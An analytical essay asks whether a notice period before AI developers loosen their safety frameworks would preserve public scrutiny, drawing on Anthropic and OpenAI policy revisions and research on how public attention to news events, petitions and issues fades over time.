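# Whether public scrutiny outlasts a notice period before weakened AI safety policies take effect

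## What notice before a loosening is for, and what AI developers give now

AI developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which dangerous capabilities they test their models for and what safeguards they then apply. These capabilities typically include helping someone build a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems, and automating AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. Sixteen companies promised to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more made the same promise later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published theirs, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

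Developers also rewrite these policies, sometimes giving themselves more freedom. Some people therefore propose that developers be required to announce a weakening weeks or months before it takes effect, so that outsiders can respond. But outsiders lose interest. If critics, employees and reporters have done so by the time the change takes effect, the delay has achieved nothing and may even have helped the company.

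### Loosenings and their two dates

A loosening is a change that lets a developer do something its safety framework previously ruled out, or that drops one of the developer's duties. OpenAI made a clear one in April 2025. The company had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI now said it would consider releasing "high risk" models once it had taken steps to reduce the danger, and even "critical risk" ones if a rival had already released something similar. Loosenings can also be small. Anthropic used to have to give all staff with regular clearance the full text of its Risk Reports, the documents in which it assesses the dangers of its models. Since July 2026 it has had to give the full text to at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with some redactions.

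Few revisions only loosen a policy. The July 2026 revision also required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts the public version of a report. When Anthropic rewrote its whole framework in February 2026, it added reporting duties. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, it also turned some of its unilateral commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. Any rule about notice would need someone to decide which revisions count as loosenings, because a developer has an incentive to describe its own as clarifications.

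A notice period is the time between a change's announcement date, when the developer makes it public, and its effective date, when it begins to govern what the developer does. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which concerns the rules for customers, appeared on October 8 with an effective date of November 12, 35 days later. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, which covers the company's own conduct, took effect on February 24, the day Anthropic (2026) announced it. Customers got notice because they have to comply with the usage policy and need time to arrange it. Nobody outside Anthropic has to comply with its safety framework, so the only reason to give outsiders notice of a change to it is to let them object.

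### Why a delay might help, and why it might not

The case for notice holds only if outsiders can find and understand the change before it takes effect, have some way to put pressure on the developer, and apply that pressure in time to alter the outcome.

The first premise has modest support. After version 3.0 came out, readers told Anthropic that two passages were unclear, and the company issued a corrected version 37 days later. So outsiders do read these documents closely, and a developer can act on their comments within weeks. But these readers were commenting on a policy already in force, and by Anthropic's account neither correction significantly changed the substance. It is much easier to get a company to clarify a definition than to give up a freedom it wants.

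The second premise is about leverage. No outsider can veto a change to a voluntary policy, so the pressure has to come through the developer's reputation, staff, customers or the courts. That pressure depends on what people took the old policy to be. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that, from an outsider's perspective, Anthropic's earlier fixed safety levels were meant to bind the company, so that it would have to either keep a burdensome commitment or admit that it had not. Loosening the policy lets the company avoid both. Notice would restore some of the embarrassment, since the company would have to say publicly that it plans to drop a commitment while still bound by it.

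As for the third premise, a company can withdraw an announced plan fairly easily. Once it has acted on the plan, how hard that is to undo depends on what it did. It can restore a reporting duty at any time, but it cannot recall a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) someone has stolen or published. Notice is therefore most useful for loosenings that permit something irreversible.

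The worry on the other side is that delay gives opposition time to fade. While the change is news, the company can truthfully say that nothing has happened yet, and by the time the change takes effect, it is no longer news. The economist Anthony Downs described the general pattern in 1972 as the issue-attention cycle, in which public interest in a problem rises and then fades while the problem remains. A company might also choose an announcement date because few people will be paying attention, which is called strategic timing. If few people object during the notice period, the company can later cite their silence as consent.

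Even if attention to a loosening fades before the change takes effect, most of it can still come while the company is able to back down. Suppose, for illustration, that attention has a half-life of one week, meaning that it falls by half every week. Over the 35 days' notice that Anthropic gave its customers, it would halve five times, leaving about 3 percent of the original level on the effective date. On the same assumption, about 97 percent of all the attention the loosening would ever receive would fall within the notice period. With no notice, all of it would come after the change was in force.

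Fading attention does not defeat the proposal by itself, but it does if developers respond to lasting pressure and can safely ignore a brief peak. Their sensible strategy is then to announce the change, wait out a couple of weeks of criticism and proceed. The proposal would look better if attention rose again at the effective date, which reporters and critics would at least know in advance.

### The exchange of May 2025

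The argument about notice has already come up over a real loosening. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on May 14, 2025, narrowed the list of thieves from whom Anthropic had to protect its model weights under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards than it was then using. Anthropic's version history (2026) describes the edit as "a minor revision" to a footnote. The revised footnote excluded "sophisticated insiders", roughly, employees who already have access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic reasoned that few employees were capable of stealing the weights, and that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to get it by tricking a model than by stealing one. Eight days later, on May 22, it announced that it was applying ASL-3 protections to its new model, Claude Opus 4.

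The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected the next day. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, his years-long thread of short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, Greenblatt (2024) wrote that "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute so you can meet requirements" is not how safety policies should work. He pointed out that outsiders did not know how many employees the exclusion covered, and that it might be a large share of the technical staff. The timing also made him suspect that Anthropic had been out of compliance with the old standard before changing it, though he listed several ways it might have complied.

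Owen Cotton-Barratt, another researcher, replied on May 26 with a tentative defense of late changes. He wrote that developers do not understand the risks well in advance and learn more as the decision approaches, so an unbiased developer could sometimes conclude that a lower bar is right. In his view, a developer that did understand the risks well in advance could not justify lowering the bar at the last moment. He granted that a biased developer would also lower the bar late and that outsiders have trouble telling the two apart. He thought voluntary policies give less assurance than people suppose and are mainly useful for showing how a company is thinking at a given moment.

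Greenblatt replied that safety policies are valuable largely because outsiders get to criticize them ahead of time and press for better ones. If a company changes its policy at the last minute, he wrote, people may not have time to understand the change and respond. He wanted a norm, not a prohibition, under which weakening a policy just as it comes to apply would count as somewhat bad by default, especially without a satisfactory explanation. Cotton-Barratt, who had been defending late changes, said he was fairly sympathetic to this and suggested that developers might specify a period for public comment before a change takes effect. He thought even a short period could add some value.

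Cotton-Barratt's original point is a good argument against forbidding late changes but a weaker one against delaying them, because a developer that has honestly learned something can usually explain it in public and wait a month. However, the developer might have to hold back a finished model to satisfy a requirement it now has good reason to think pointless, while its competitors face no such delay. An exemption for urgent cases would solve this, but nearly every loosening made just before a release will look urgent to the company making it.

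Greenblatt published nine days after the change and one day after Anthropic announced the protections it applied to. A one-week notice period would have ended before his criticism appeared, but a month would have been long enough. The release seems to have drawn more attention to the edit than the edit itself did, which would be a small second peak in scrutiny such as the case for notice requires. This is weak evidence, since it involves one writer and one footnote. Greenblatt added that such criticism is "quite time consuming and costly" for him, that he had therefore kept some concerns about AI companies private, and that the same is probably true of other people. If checking the details of policies depends on a few people's spare time, a longer notice period helps only if one of them has time during it.

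### What developers promise now

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, Anthropic commits to publishing each new version "prior to or on its effective date" and logging the differences. The notice period can therefore be zero, and in practice it has been. In Anthropic's version history, the entry for each of the seven updates from version 2.0, in October 2024, to version 3.3, in May 2026, has the same date as the new text's effective date. Directors and trustees see changes before the public does, because the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer propose them and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board.

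Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) moved many of the company's plans out of the main policy and into a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that the company describes as subject to change and not as hard commitments. The company says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because the company cannot meet it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives old goals once the company has completed or meaningfully modified them, which gives outsiders a useful record of changes but no advance warning. A notice rule that covered only the text of the main policy would miss any weakening of those goals.

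OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets new legal requirements, commits it to publish material changes and its reasons for them "within 30 days of the update". The public could therefore learn of a change as late as 30 days after it happens. The company also has an older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI announced the loosened version of that framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) on April 15, 2025, the same date that appears on the new text.

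That version also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards without amending the document. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, if a rival releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires of itself. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that its own reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also stay more protective than the rival and publicly acknowledge the adjustment, though not necessarily in advance. Strictly, this would not be a loosening, since the framework already permits it, but anyone who wants notice of a loosening presumably wants notice of this too.

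Less is clear about Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. None of the three is known to have promised to wait before a loosening takes effect. METR found that all twelve published frameworks provide for updates, which it describes as an intention to revise the policy periodically and a protocol for doing so. A developer can have such a provision and still put a change into force on the day it publishes it, as Anthropic does.

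California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) does not require notice before a developer weakens its safety framework. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. They must publish any material change within thirty days of making it, but the change can take effect immediately. Anthropic welcomed the law, saying that developers could no longer abandon their safety commitments "quietly". The company meets the law's requirement with a separate compliance document and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

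No developer is known to have bound itself to a delay before loosening a safety policy. No weakened AI safety policy has had a notice period, so nobody can directly study how public opposition changes during one. The question can be answered only by analogy, from fields where people have measured attention, comment and protest over time, and from what critics did after developers loosened policies without notice.

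### Three kinds of scrutiny

Those fields measure different things, and "scrutiny" covers at least three of them. One is mass attention, meaning what the general public reads, searches for and talks about. It is the easiest of the three to measure, using page views, searches or the volume of news, and most figures on how fast interest fades describe mass attention.

Standing watchers are the people and organizations, such as Greenblatt and METR, whose continuing job or interest is to follow AI developers, whether or not the public is paying attention. Some of this work is now automatic. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' policy pages, recorded on August 19, 2026 that OpenAI had rearranged its page on safety standards since June and replaced some of the publications featured there. A tracker like this finds edits at any time, even when few people are watching, but someone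 still has to work out whether they matter.

Mobilization is action that puts pressure on a developer, such as letters, resignations, lawsuits, boycotts or press campaigns. It need not rise and fall with the other two. A watcher can follow a policy for years without influencing the company that wrote it, and many people can read about a change without acting. Mobilization also takes time, because people have to find each other, agree on a text and perhaps hire a lawyer, so it may still be growing when page views are almost back to normal.

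## How fast public attention to a news event fades

Researchers have measured how quickly the public loses interest in plane crashes, hurricanes, shootings, celebrity deaths and bankruptcies, mostly by counting Wikipedia page views, social media posts or news articles day by day. In most of these cases attention fell steeply within days of its peak and then much more slowly, leaving a small remainder that lasted for months. If public attention to the weakening of an AI safety policy followed the same pattern, most of it would be gone two weeks after the announcement, and only slightly more would be gone by the end of a six-month notice period than by the end of a one-month period.

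### Fast and slow decay

How much more attention is lost during a longer wait depends on the shape of the decline. Under exponential decay, attention loses the same fraction of what remains every day. In the earlier example, where attention halves every week, less than a ten-millionth of it would be left after half a year.

Under power-law decay, attention loses the same fraction each time the elapsed time doubles, so it falls by the same proportion between days 30 and 60 as between days 1 and 2. The exponent determines that fraction. With an exponent of 0.3, which appears twice in the studies below, each doubling removes about 19 percent. Attention therefore declines more and more slowly, and a few extra months make little difference.

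In two-phase decay, attention is the sum of a part that fades fast and a part that fades slowly. The usual interpretation is that a large part of the audience soon loses interest and a small part stays interested. The fast decline accounts for nearly all of the drop in attention in the first days, and the slow decline for nearly all of it after a few weeks, when a notice period would end.

### Single articles last hours

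The shortest measured fade times are for individual articles. Dezső, Almaas and colleagues, in *Fifteen Minutes of Fame* (2005), used the log files of Hungary's largest news portal to follow about 250,000 visitors and 3,908 news items for a month in late 2002. On average, an item received 28 percent of its visits on the day it appeared and 7 percent the next day. After about four days, visits settled at a low, roughly constant rate. An item took an average of 36 hours to receive half of its eventual visitors. Most items took less time than that, because a few long-lived items raised the average.

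The decline followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.3. Dezső and colleagues explain this by how irregularly people visit a news site. Visits come in bursts with long gaps in between, so someone who comes back after a week may read last week's story for the first time. If each person reads an item only once and the gaps vary as widely as they did on this portal, their model predicts an exponent of about 0.2, which matches the measured value within its margin of error. The long tail of readers would then consist largely of people who arrived late, not people who stayed interested.

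Wu and Huberman (2007), in *Novelty and Collective Attention*, studied Digg, a website whose users voted for news stories they liked. In their model, people who know a story pass it on to others, so votes grow by a percentage each minute, but a "novelty" factor steadily reduces that percentage. They estimated the factor from 1,110 stories tracked minute by minute. It had a half-life of 69 minutes and fell below 3 percent of its starting value within three hours. It followed a stretched exponential, which declines more slowly than an exponential but faster than a power law. Stories usually stayed on Digg's front page for one to two hours, so the half-life probably reflects the site's layout as well as how quickly users lost interest.

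How fast attention fades also depends on a story's subject. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *The Hidden Geometry of Attention Diffusion*, found the same shape in 3,553 other Digg stories. Among the ten most popular categories, politics faded fastest and health slowest. Using different news click data, *Is This News Still Interesting to You?* (2025) reports that consumer news took more than two weeks to collect 90 percent of its clicks, while sports news took about 10 hours. Readers may therefore lose interest in a weakened AI safety policy sooner if they see it as a political dispute than if they see it as a question about the safety of a product they use.

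Comments on news articles also fade quickly, even though writing one takes more effort than clicking. Medo, Mariani and Lü (2020), in *Simple regularities in the dynamics of online news impact*, examined the most-commented tenth of articles in samples from the BBC and the New York Times. The rate of new comments declined exponentially, with a half-life of about 3.5 hours at the BBC and 2.7 hours at the New York Times. *Measuring the impact of hits* (2026) gives a somewhat faster decline for the BBC, equivalent to a half-life of a little over two hours. Medo and colleagues suggest that comments arrive over too short a period to reveal any slower phase of decline.

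Some of these half-lives are short partly because of how researchers define them. *Half-life of Youtube News Videos* (2025), for example, reports country averages of 4 to 15 hours, but it measures how long a video takes to collect half of its first day's views, so the result cannot exceed 24 hours. More importantly, a subject can stay in the news after people stop reading a particular article, and someone who has finished one story about a company may open another the next day. Whether scrutiny outlasts a notice period depends on how long people follow the event, and measuring that requires counting everything they read or write about it.

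### Events last days or weeks

García-Gavilanes, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2016), in *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention*, measured how fast attention to aircraft crashes fades, using page views of the Wikipedia article on each crash. They had usable data for 206 crashes in the English Wikipedia and 80 in the Spanish one, and followed each for 50 days after its page views peaked. They divided each decline into three periods, estimated the boundaries from the data, and fitted a separate exponential to each period. The first, steep period usually ended between 3 and 10 days after the peak.

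The speed and length of the initial decline did not depend on how many people had died. Among crashes with more than about 40 deaths, deadlier ones only drew more attention at the peak. If the same is true when companies weaken AI safety policies, a change that draws ten times the attention at first would still have ten times as many people reading about it when it takes effect, but they would be no larger a share of the original audience. The fitted curves sometimes failed when there was fresh news soon after the crash, such as the discovery of the plane's black box.

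A single half-life can misrepresent how attention fades, as tweets about hurricanes show. In *Hurricanes and hashtags*, Arnold, Dewhurst and colleagues (2020) counted mentions of 75 Atlantic hurricanes in a sample of about a tenth of all tweets from 2009 to 2019. When they fitted one exponential curve to the use of each storm's hashtag over time, the median half-life was 5.3 days. They found that this curve fit large storms poorly, because mentions of them fell quickly and then lingered.

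Arnold and colleagues therefore modeled two populations for the 50 storms that had enough data. The first loses interest quickly and passes some of its attention to the second, which loses interest slowly. For hashtags, the fast population had an average half-life of 1.3 days and the slow one a median half-life of 23 days. The figure of about five days blends the two. They speculate that the fast population was mostly people affected by the storm, and that the slow one was mostly people such as reporters and nonprofit staff who were writing about the storm or sharing information about relief. The slow population would be the standing watchers of hurricanes, but the researchers did not check who had written the tweets.

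Attention to Hurricane Maria, which devastated Puerto Rico in 2017, faded unusually slowly. Its hashtag had the lowest peak among the eight most damaging storms but lasted the longest, taking more than five months to collect 90 percent of its mentions for the year. The hashtag for Hurricane Harvey, a month earlier, took about two weeks. Arnold and colleagues cite the long crisis after Maria as a likely reason. An event can hold attention if it keeps producing consequences, but a weakened AI safety policy has few consequences to report during a notice period because it has not yet taken effect.

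News coverage may fade more slowly than readership. For *Tracking the Temporal Dynamics of News Coverage of Catastrophic and Violent Events*, Lugos and Gruppi (2026) collected 126,602 online articles published from a week before to 30 days after each of 12 deadly events in the United States. Six were disasters, such as the 2023 Maui wildfires, and six were attacks, such as the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde. Coverage peaked on day 5 and returned to its baseline after about 10 days.

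On the peak day, outlets published about 8 or 9 percent of all their articles on an event. By day 10, coverage had fallen to the baseline of about 3 percent a day, which was still roughly a third of the peak. If outlets had spread their articles evenly over the 38 days, each day would have had 2.6 percent. The researchers identified articles by their keywords and wording, so they may have included some unrelated ones. By day 30, articles about attacks gave more prominence to legislation and to the suspect, and articles about disasters gave more to federal aid. There was less coverage by then, but a larger share of it concerned what governments should do, which is the kind of coverage that critics of a weakened AI safety policy would want.

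Attention can fade more slowly in other media than on a news site. *Mapping the Podcast Ecosystem with the Structured Podcast Research Corpus* (2024) describes how podcasts quickly took up policing and protest after the murder of George Floyd in 2020, then dropped the subject much more gradually over the following weeks. However, the murder was one of the largest news stories of that year, and only podcasts in the news category gave it significant attention.

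### A model with two audiences

The most useful model for thinking about notice periods comes from Igarashi, Okada and colleagues (2022), in *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point*. They took daily page views of English Wikipedia articles on earthquakes, deaths of notable people, aviation accidents, mass murders and terrorist attacks between July 2015 and June 2020, and followed each for 300 days. Their equation for attention t days after the peak is

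S(t) = C₁·e^(−βt) + C₂·t^(−α)

S(t) is the day's page views as a fraction of the peak day's. The term C₁·e^(−βt) represents short-interest users, whose numbers fall exponentially at rate β. Igarashi and colleagues chose an exponential for this group because they assumed that individuals forget independently of each other at a steady rate. The term C₂·t^(−α) represents long-interest users, whose numbers fall as a power law with exponent α. They chose a power law here because it implies that these users influence one another, for instance by continuing to discuss the event. C₁ and C₂ set the sizes of the two groups.

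The median β was similar for all five kinds of event, ranging from 0.39 to 0.45. At that rate, the short-interest group lost about a third of its remaining members each day, a half-life of less than two days. The median α was between 0.30 and 0.33 for aviation accidents, mass murders and terrorist attacks, but 0.22 for deaths of notable people and 0.48 for earthquakes.

The researchers also calculated the day when long-interest users began to outnumber short-interest ones. The median was day 10 or 11 for every kind of event, close to the end of the period of steep decline that García-Gavilanes and colleagues had found for plane crashes. Individual events varied considerably, but for most the change came within the first 40 days.

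### What six months' notice would cost

The table below uses these medians to estimate roughly how much attention would remain on different effective dates. Its figures are illustrative, and Igarashi and colleagues do not report them. The calculation assumes β = 0.4, α = 0.3, C₁ = 1 and a switch at day 10.5. The two groups are equal at the switch, so C₂ must be about 0.030. The power-law term is undefined on day zero, so the calculation sets the peak at 100 percent.

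| Days after the peak | Short-interest users | Long-interest users | Total, as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.1% | 1.7% | 7.8% |
| 10.5 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 30 | 0.0006% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 90 | effectively zero | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 180 | effectively zero | 0.6% | 0.6% |

With only the exponential part, attention at day 30 would be about 6 millionths of its peak. Adding the slow group makes it nearly two thousand times larger.

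Most of the loss comes in the first two weeks. Attention falls to 1.7 percent of its peak by day 14, then drops only another 1.1 percentage points over the next five and a half months. Extending a notice period from 30 to 180 days would therefore reduce the remaining attention by about half a percentage point of the peak. The choice between one week and one month matters far more, because 7.8 percent of the peak would remain after a week and only 1.1 percent after a month. But as Greenblatt's objection to Anthropic's footnote showed, a week may be too short for critics to notice a change.

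The loss is larger as a share of the people still reading after a month, whose number falls by about 42 percent between day 30 and day 180. But on the same assumptions, days 31 to 180 would together bring slightly more views than the peak day did, adding about a third to the first month's total. Roughly 70 percent of all views in the first six months would still come within two weeks of the peak.

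Other plausible values give similar results. Attention would fall from 1.2 percent of the peak at day 30 to 0.5 percent at day 180 with the medians for earthquakes, and from 0.8 to 0.5 percent with those for deaths of notable people. But the calculation combines medians that the researchers estimated separately, so it may not describe any actual event well.

The number of people still reading also depends on the size of the peak. If 100,000 people read about a weakened policy on its busiest day, about 1,100 a day would still be reading after a month and 640 after six months. If 2,000 people did, the numbers would be 22 and 13. The model is based on events that drew substantial attention. Igarashi and colleagues excluded events whose busiest day had fewer than 1,000 page views or came five or more days after the event, which removed about 60 percent of their events. Attention to less famous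 events can end almost immediately. *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands* (2026) identified 4,567 landslide stories from around the world in the German press, and the median story lasted one day. Attention to a changed footnote in a safety framework may be more like attention to a distant landslide than to a plane crash.

### Whether the slow group is really interested

The case for long notice periods would be stronger if the remaining 1 percent were people who cared about the event, but the data do not establish this. Igarashi and colleagues did not follow individual users. They inferred two groups from how the total changed over time, and other explanations produce a similar pattern. If Dezső and colleagues are right, many of the late readers would be hearing of the event for the first time. These readers could still become critics, but they would first have to learn what happened.

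The tail may also be ordinary background interest. In *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media*, West, Leskovec and Potts (2021) tracked mentions of 2,362 public figures before and after their deaths. Mentions dropped steeply until about day 30 and were then nearly flat. The best-fitting curve was a power law plus a constant, and the constant was close to the rate of mentions before death. The typical figure got no lasting increase in attention in the news and a lasting increase of about 4 percent on Twitter.

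If that is the right description, most people who read about an actor three months after the actor's death would have done so anyway. Igarashi and colleagues likewise write that the late page views for deaths were probably mostly "constant random page views". In their tests, the power law with a constant did slightly better than their own model for deaths and mass murders, and slightly worse for earthquakes, aviation accidents and terrorist attacks. The evidence does not show whether interest in an event keeps declining slowly or returns to an earlier level and stays there.

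This hardly affects the choice between one and six months, since both curves are almost flat by then, but it greatly affects estimates of how much scrutiny a developer would face on the effective date. Many people read about AI companies every day, mostly for reasons unrelated to safety policy. A count of people reading about OpenAI six months after it loosened a policy would include all of these readers, and would greatly overstate how many remembered the change.

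### Company news

Bankruptcies are a better model for a policy change than deaths and disasters, which are sudden, come with pictures and victims, and can't be reversed. Jagodnik, Dekel and Bartal (2024), in *Persistence of collective memory of corporate bankruptcy events discussed on X (Twitter)*, studied 74 American companies that filed for Chapter 11, a form of bankruptcy in which a company usually keeps operating. They counted posts on X mentioning each company from 30 days before it announced the filing to 30 days after. Mentions spiked on the day of the announcement and leveled off around day 17, about a week later than page views did for disasters.

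The researchers classed 48 of the 74 companies as having high persistence, meaning that mentions on at least one day after day 17 exceeded the company's daily average before the bankruptcy. This test is easy to meet, because the busiest of thirteen days will often exceed an average by chance. The curves they fitted are better evidence. For the other 26 companies, the slower-changing part of the attention had a half-life of about 17 days. For the 48, it rose by about 1 percent a day within the month.

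Jagodnik and colleagues attribute the variety to the fact that a bankruptcy keeps developing, whereas a crash or a death is over once it has happened. A plan to weaken a safety policy would also be unfinished during the notice period, since the company could still amend or withdraw it. But a bankruptcy leads to court hearings and creditors' demands, which generate further news. A company that has announced a weaker policy can say nothing more until the policy takes effect.

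In financial news, too, how long coverage lasts depends heavily on the kind of story. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (2026) grouped articles about companies into continuing stories and found that 55 percent of articles were follow-ups to earlier ones. It estimated that follow-ups became rare after up to 90 days for mergers and legal disputes, some weeks for news about leadership and operations, and two days for commentary. Coverage of a weakened AI safety policy would probably begin as commentary or news about operations, but a lawsuit would turn it into a legal story, which can last through a three-month notice period.

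### From reading to acting

The best data on how fast people stop acting on an issue, as opposed to reading about it, come from online petitions. For *Modeling the rise in Internet-based petitions* (2013), Yasseri, Hale and Margetts recorded the signatures on 19,789 petitions to the British government every hour for 18 months. They adapted Wu and Huberman's model of Digg to estimate how strongly existing signatures led to new ones. This "outreach factor" fell to 0.1 percent within 10 hours of a petition's launch.

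Half of the petitions never got a second signature, and only 0.7 percent reached the 10,000 needed for an official response. Those that reached 100,000 within three months had collected an average of 3,000 in their first 10 hours. Yasseri and colleagues conclude that a petition's fate is "virtually set" after 24 hours. Signatures can still arrive long after that. *Petition Growth and Success Rates on the UK No. 10 Downing Street* (2013) reports that petitions on the government's earlier site kept growing for a median of 27 days and a mean of 57.

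If opposition to a weakened AI safety policy grew like a petition, its size would depend largely on the first day, and the length of the notice period would hardly matter. But Yasseri and colleagues limit their conclusion to action that requires very little of each participant and is open to a very large number of people. Other research they cite, on protest recruitment, found the opposite pattern, with a slow start followed by rapid growth once people saw others taking part. A staff letter or a lawsuit requires far more of the people involved than a petition does, so it may be closer to that pattern.

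Unlike a policy change announced in advance, a plane crash has no effective date that could bring attention back. The nearest equivalent is an anniversary, and West and colleagues found that mentions of public figures rose slightly one year after their deaths. Petitions can have deadlines, and *The Message or the Messenger?* (2017), which covers 3,682 petitions, shows that signatures on many of them surged just before a 30-day cutoff.

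## The issue-attention cycle and public concern about AI

The studies of page views and hashtags follow single events. The weakening of a safety policy is also a single event, but it belongs to a larger subject, the dangers of AI, and public interest in that subject changes over months and years. Reporters and readers will probably pay more attention to a weakened policy in a month when people are more afraid of AI.

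The best-known account of these longer movements is Downs's issue-attention cycle. In "Up and Down with Ecology," an essay about the sudden American interest in the environment, he argued that the public's sense of crisis depends less on how bad a problem is than on a regular pattern of rising interest followed by boredom. Thingfinder's blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reprints most of the theory.

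### Downs's five stages

Downs thought that the stages almost always come in the same order, though their length varies:

1. A bad situation exists, and some experts or interest groups may be alarmed, but the public has not noticed. Conditions are usually worse at this point than they will be when the public does notice.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, which is also confident that society can solve the problem fairly quickly.
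3. People gradually realize that a solution would be very expensive and that large groups, often including themselves, benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Intense interest declines.
5. The issue enters what Downs called "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest."

In his account, interest declines because some people get discouraged, some feel threatened by the problem and avoid thinking about it, and some get bored. Most people feel a mixture of the three. By then, another issue is usually entering its own period of alarm and drawing public attention away.

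A notice period would affect these reactions differently. People who gave up because nothing seemed likely to work might return if a company could still back down. People who got bored would need something new to draw them back, and little happens between an announcement and the date a policy takes effect.

Downs thought that public attention to an issue has lasting effects even after it fades. While interest is high, governments create agencies and programs, and these almost always survive the loss of interest. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the American government set up for its War on Poverty and kept after poverty had faded as a public issue. He also thought that problems that have been through the cycle get more attention on average than problems the public has never discovered.

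Safety frameworks and the organizations that check them are arguably institutions of this kind, but the durability that Downs saw in public bodies may not extend to voluntary policies. A developer can rewrite its own framework in a day, without the law or formal order that a government usually needs to abolish an agency.

### What later research found

Downs described the cycle but did not measure it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it on the American government. Peters and Hogwood used an official manual to list 2,071 changes to federal organizations between March 1933 and July 1982, and classed each as the creation of a new body, the replacement of an existing one, or an abolition. They treated these changes as a sign of how much political attention a subject was getting.

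Almost all of the 15 policy areas had a clear peak decade. The peak decade's share of an area's changes ranged from 29 percent for natural resources to 67 percent for the environment, which peaked in the 1970s. Peters and Hogwood also report that activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak than before it, which supports Downs's claim about lasting effects.

That average probably overstates the support, because the decades in their data differ in length. The "1930s" start in 1933 and the "1970s" run to the middle of 1982. In five policy areas, attention peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, so the data cover periods before and after the peak. Dividing the published counts by the number of years shows that activity was higher after the peak than before it in defense, international affairs and welfare, but lower in housing and transportation.

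Replacements rose from 38 percent of the changes to commerce organizations in the 1930s to 76 percent in the 1940s. The government had created many bodies in a short time and then spent years revising them. AI developers are at a similar point, having written their frameworks and begun to amend them.

Peters and Hogwood point out that revising a government program involves different politics from creating one. By the time a program is revised, it has staff and clients with something to lose, and the clients often have a legal right to be consulted. The people and organizations that regularly monitor AI developers have no such right, though a notice rule would give them a weak version of it.

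To compare these changes with public opinion, the researchers used 79 Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. In seven of the 12 policy areas that came up, organizational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in four it peaked in the following decade. So official action tended to coincide with public concern or follow it. But data by decade cannot show what happens within a few weeks, which is how long a company would take to decide whether to go ahead with loosening a policy.

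In a 2015 review of the theory, Gupta and Jenkins-Smith criticized it for having too many stages, for ignoring how linked issues raise or suppress attention to each other, and for neglecting how new institutions can sustain attention. The criticism about linked issues matters a good deal for AI, because someone mainly worried about jobs or cyberattacks might use a weakened safety policy as further evidence against the companies, or might ignore it.

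Attention can also follow other paths. Holt and Barkemeyer (2012) found that media coverage of climate change went through a series of cycles, while coverage of sustainable development rose in steps and did not fall back to its earlier level. Some technologies never become very controversial. Nisbet (2006) examined 25 years of plant biotechnology coverage in the New York Times and the Washington Post to explain why the subject had caused so little controversy in the United States. The factors in Nisbet's model include what type of journalist covers an issue and how much attention it gets on opinion pages. If only technology reporters cover the weakening of an AI safety policy, the wider public may never hear about it.

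Downs expected concern about the environment, his own example, to last longer than most public concerns, as the conservative blog Power Line points out, and it was still a large public issue decades later. But Slate Star Codex's *What Happened To 90s Environmentalism?* (2019) found that Google searches for "rainforests" had fallen to about 18 percent of their 2004 level, "endangered species" to 25 percent, and "pollution" to 43 percent. These figures probably exaggerate the decline, since Google reports each term as a share of all searches and people now use search engines for many more things. Even so, interest in these subjects took years to fade, whereas interest in a plane crash mostly fades within two weeks.

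### Whether AI risk is that kind of issue

Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle and that these generally share three features. AI risk has those features to different degrees.

According to Downs, one characteristic of problems that go through the issue-attention cycle is that most people suffer from them much less than a minority does, usually less than 15 percent of the population. Most people therefore have no direct experience to keep their attention on the problem. The risk of human extinction from AI is different because extinction would affect everyone. But nobody is suffering from it yet, so it holds people's attention day to day no better than a problem that affects only others.

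Public interest in AI could last much longer than the cycle predicts if many workers lose their jobs to technology. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 percent of American workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier. Interest driven by job losses would not necessarily extend to safety frameworks, which deal with matters such as biological weapons and stolen model weights and have little to do with employment.

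AI clearly has the second feature, which is that the arrangements causing the problem benefit a majority or a powerful minority. It arguably benefits both. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults. Of those who had used chatbots, 85 percent found them at least somewhat helpful, while 53 percent of all respondents thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Many people must have given both answers, as Downs would expect of a public that finds a problem threatening but would have to give something up to solve it.

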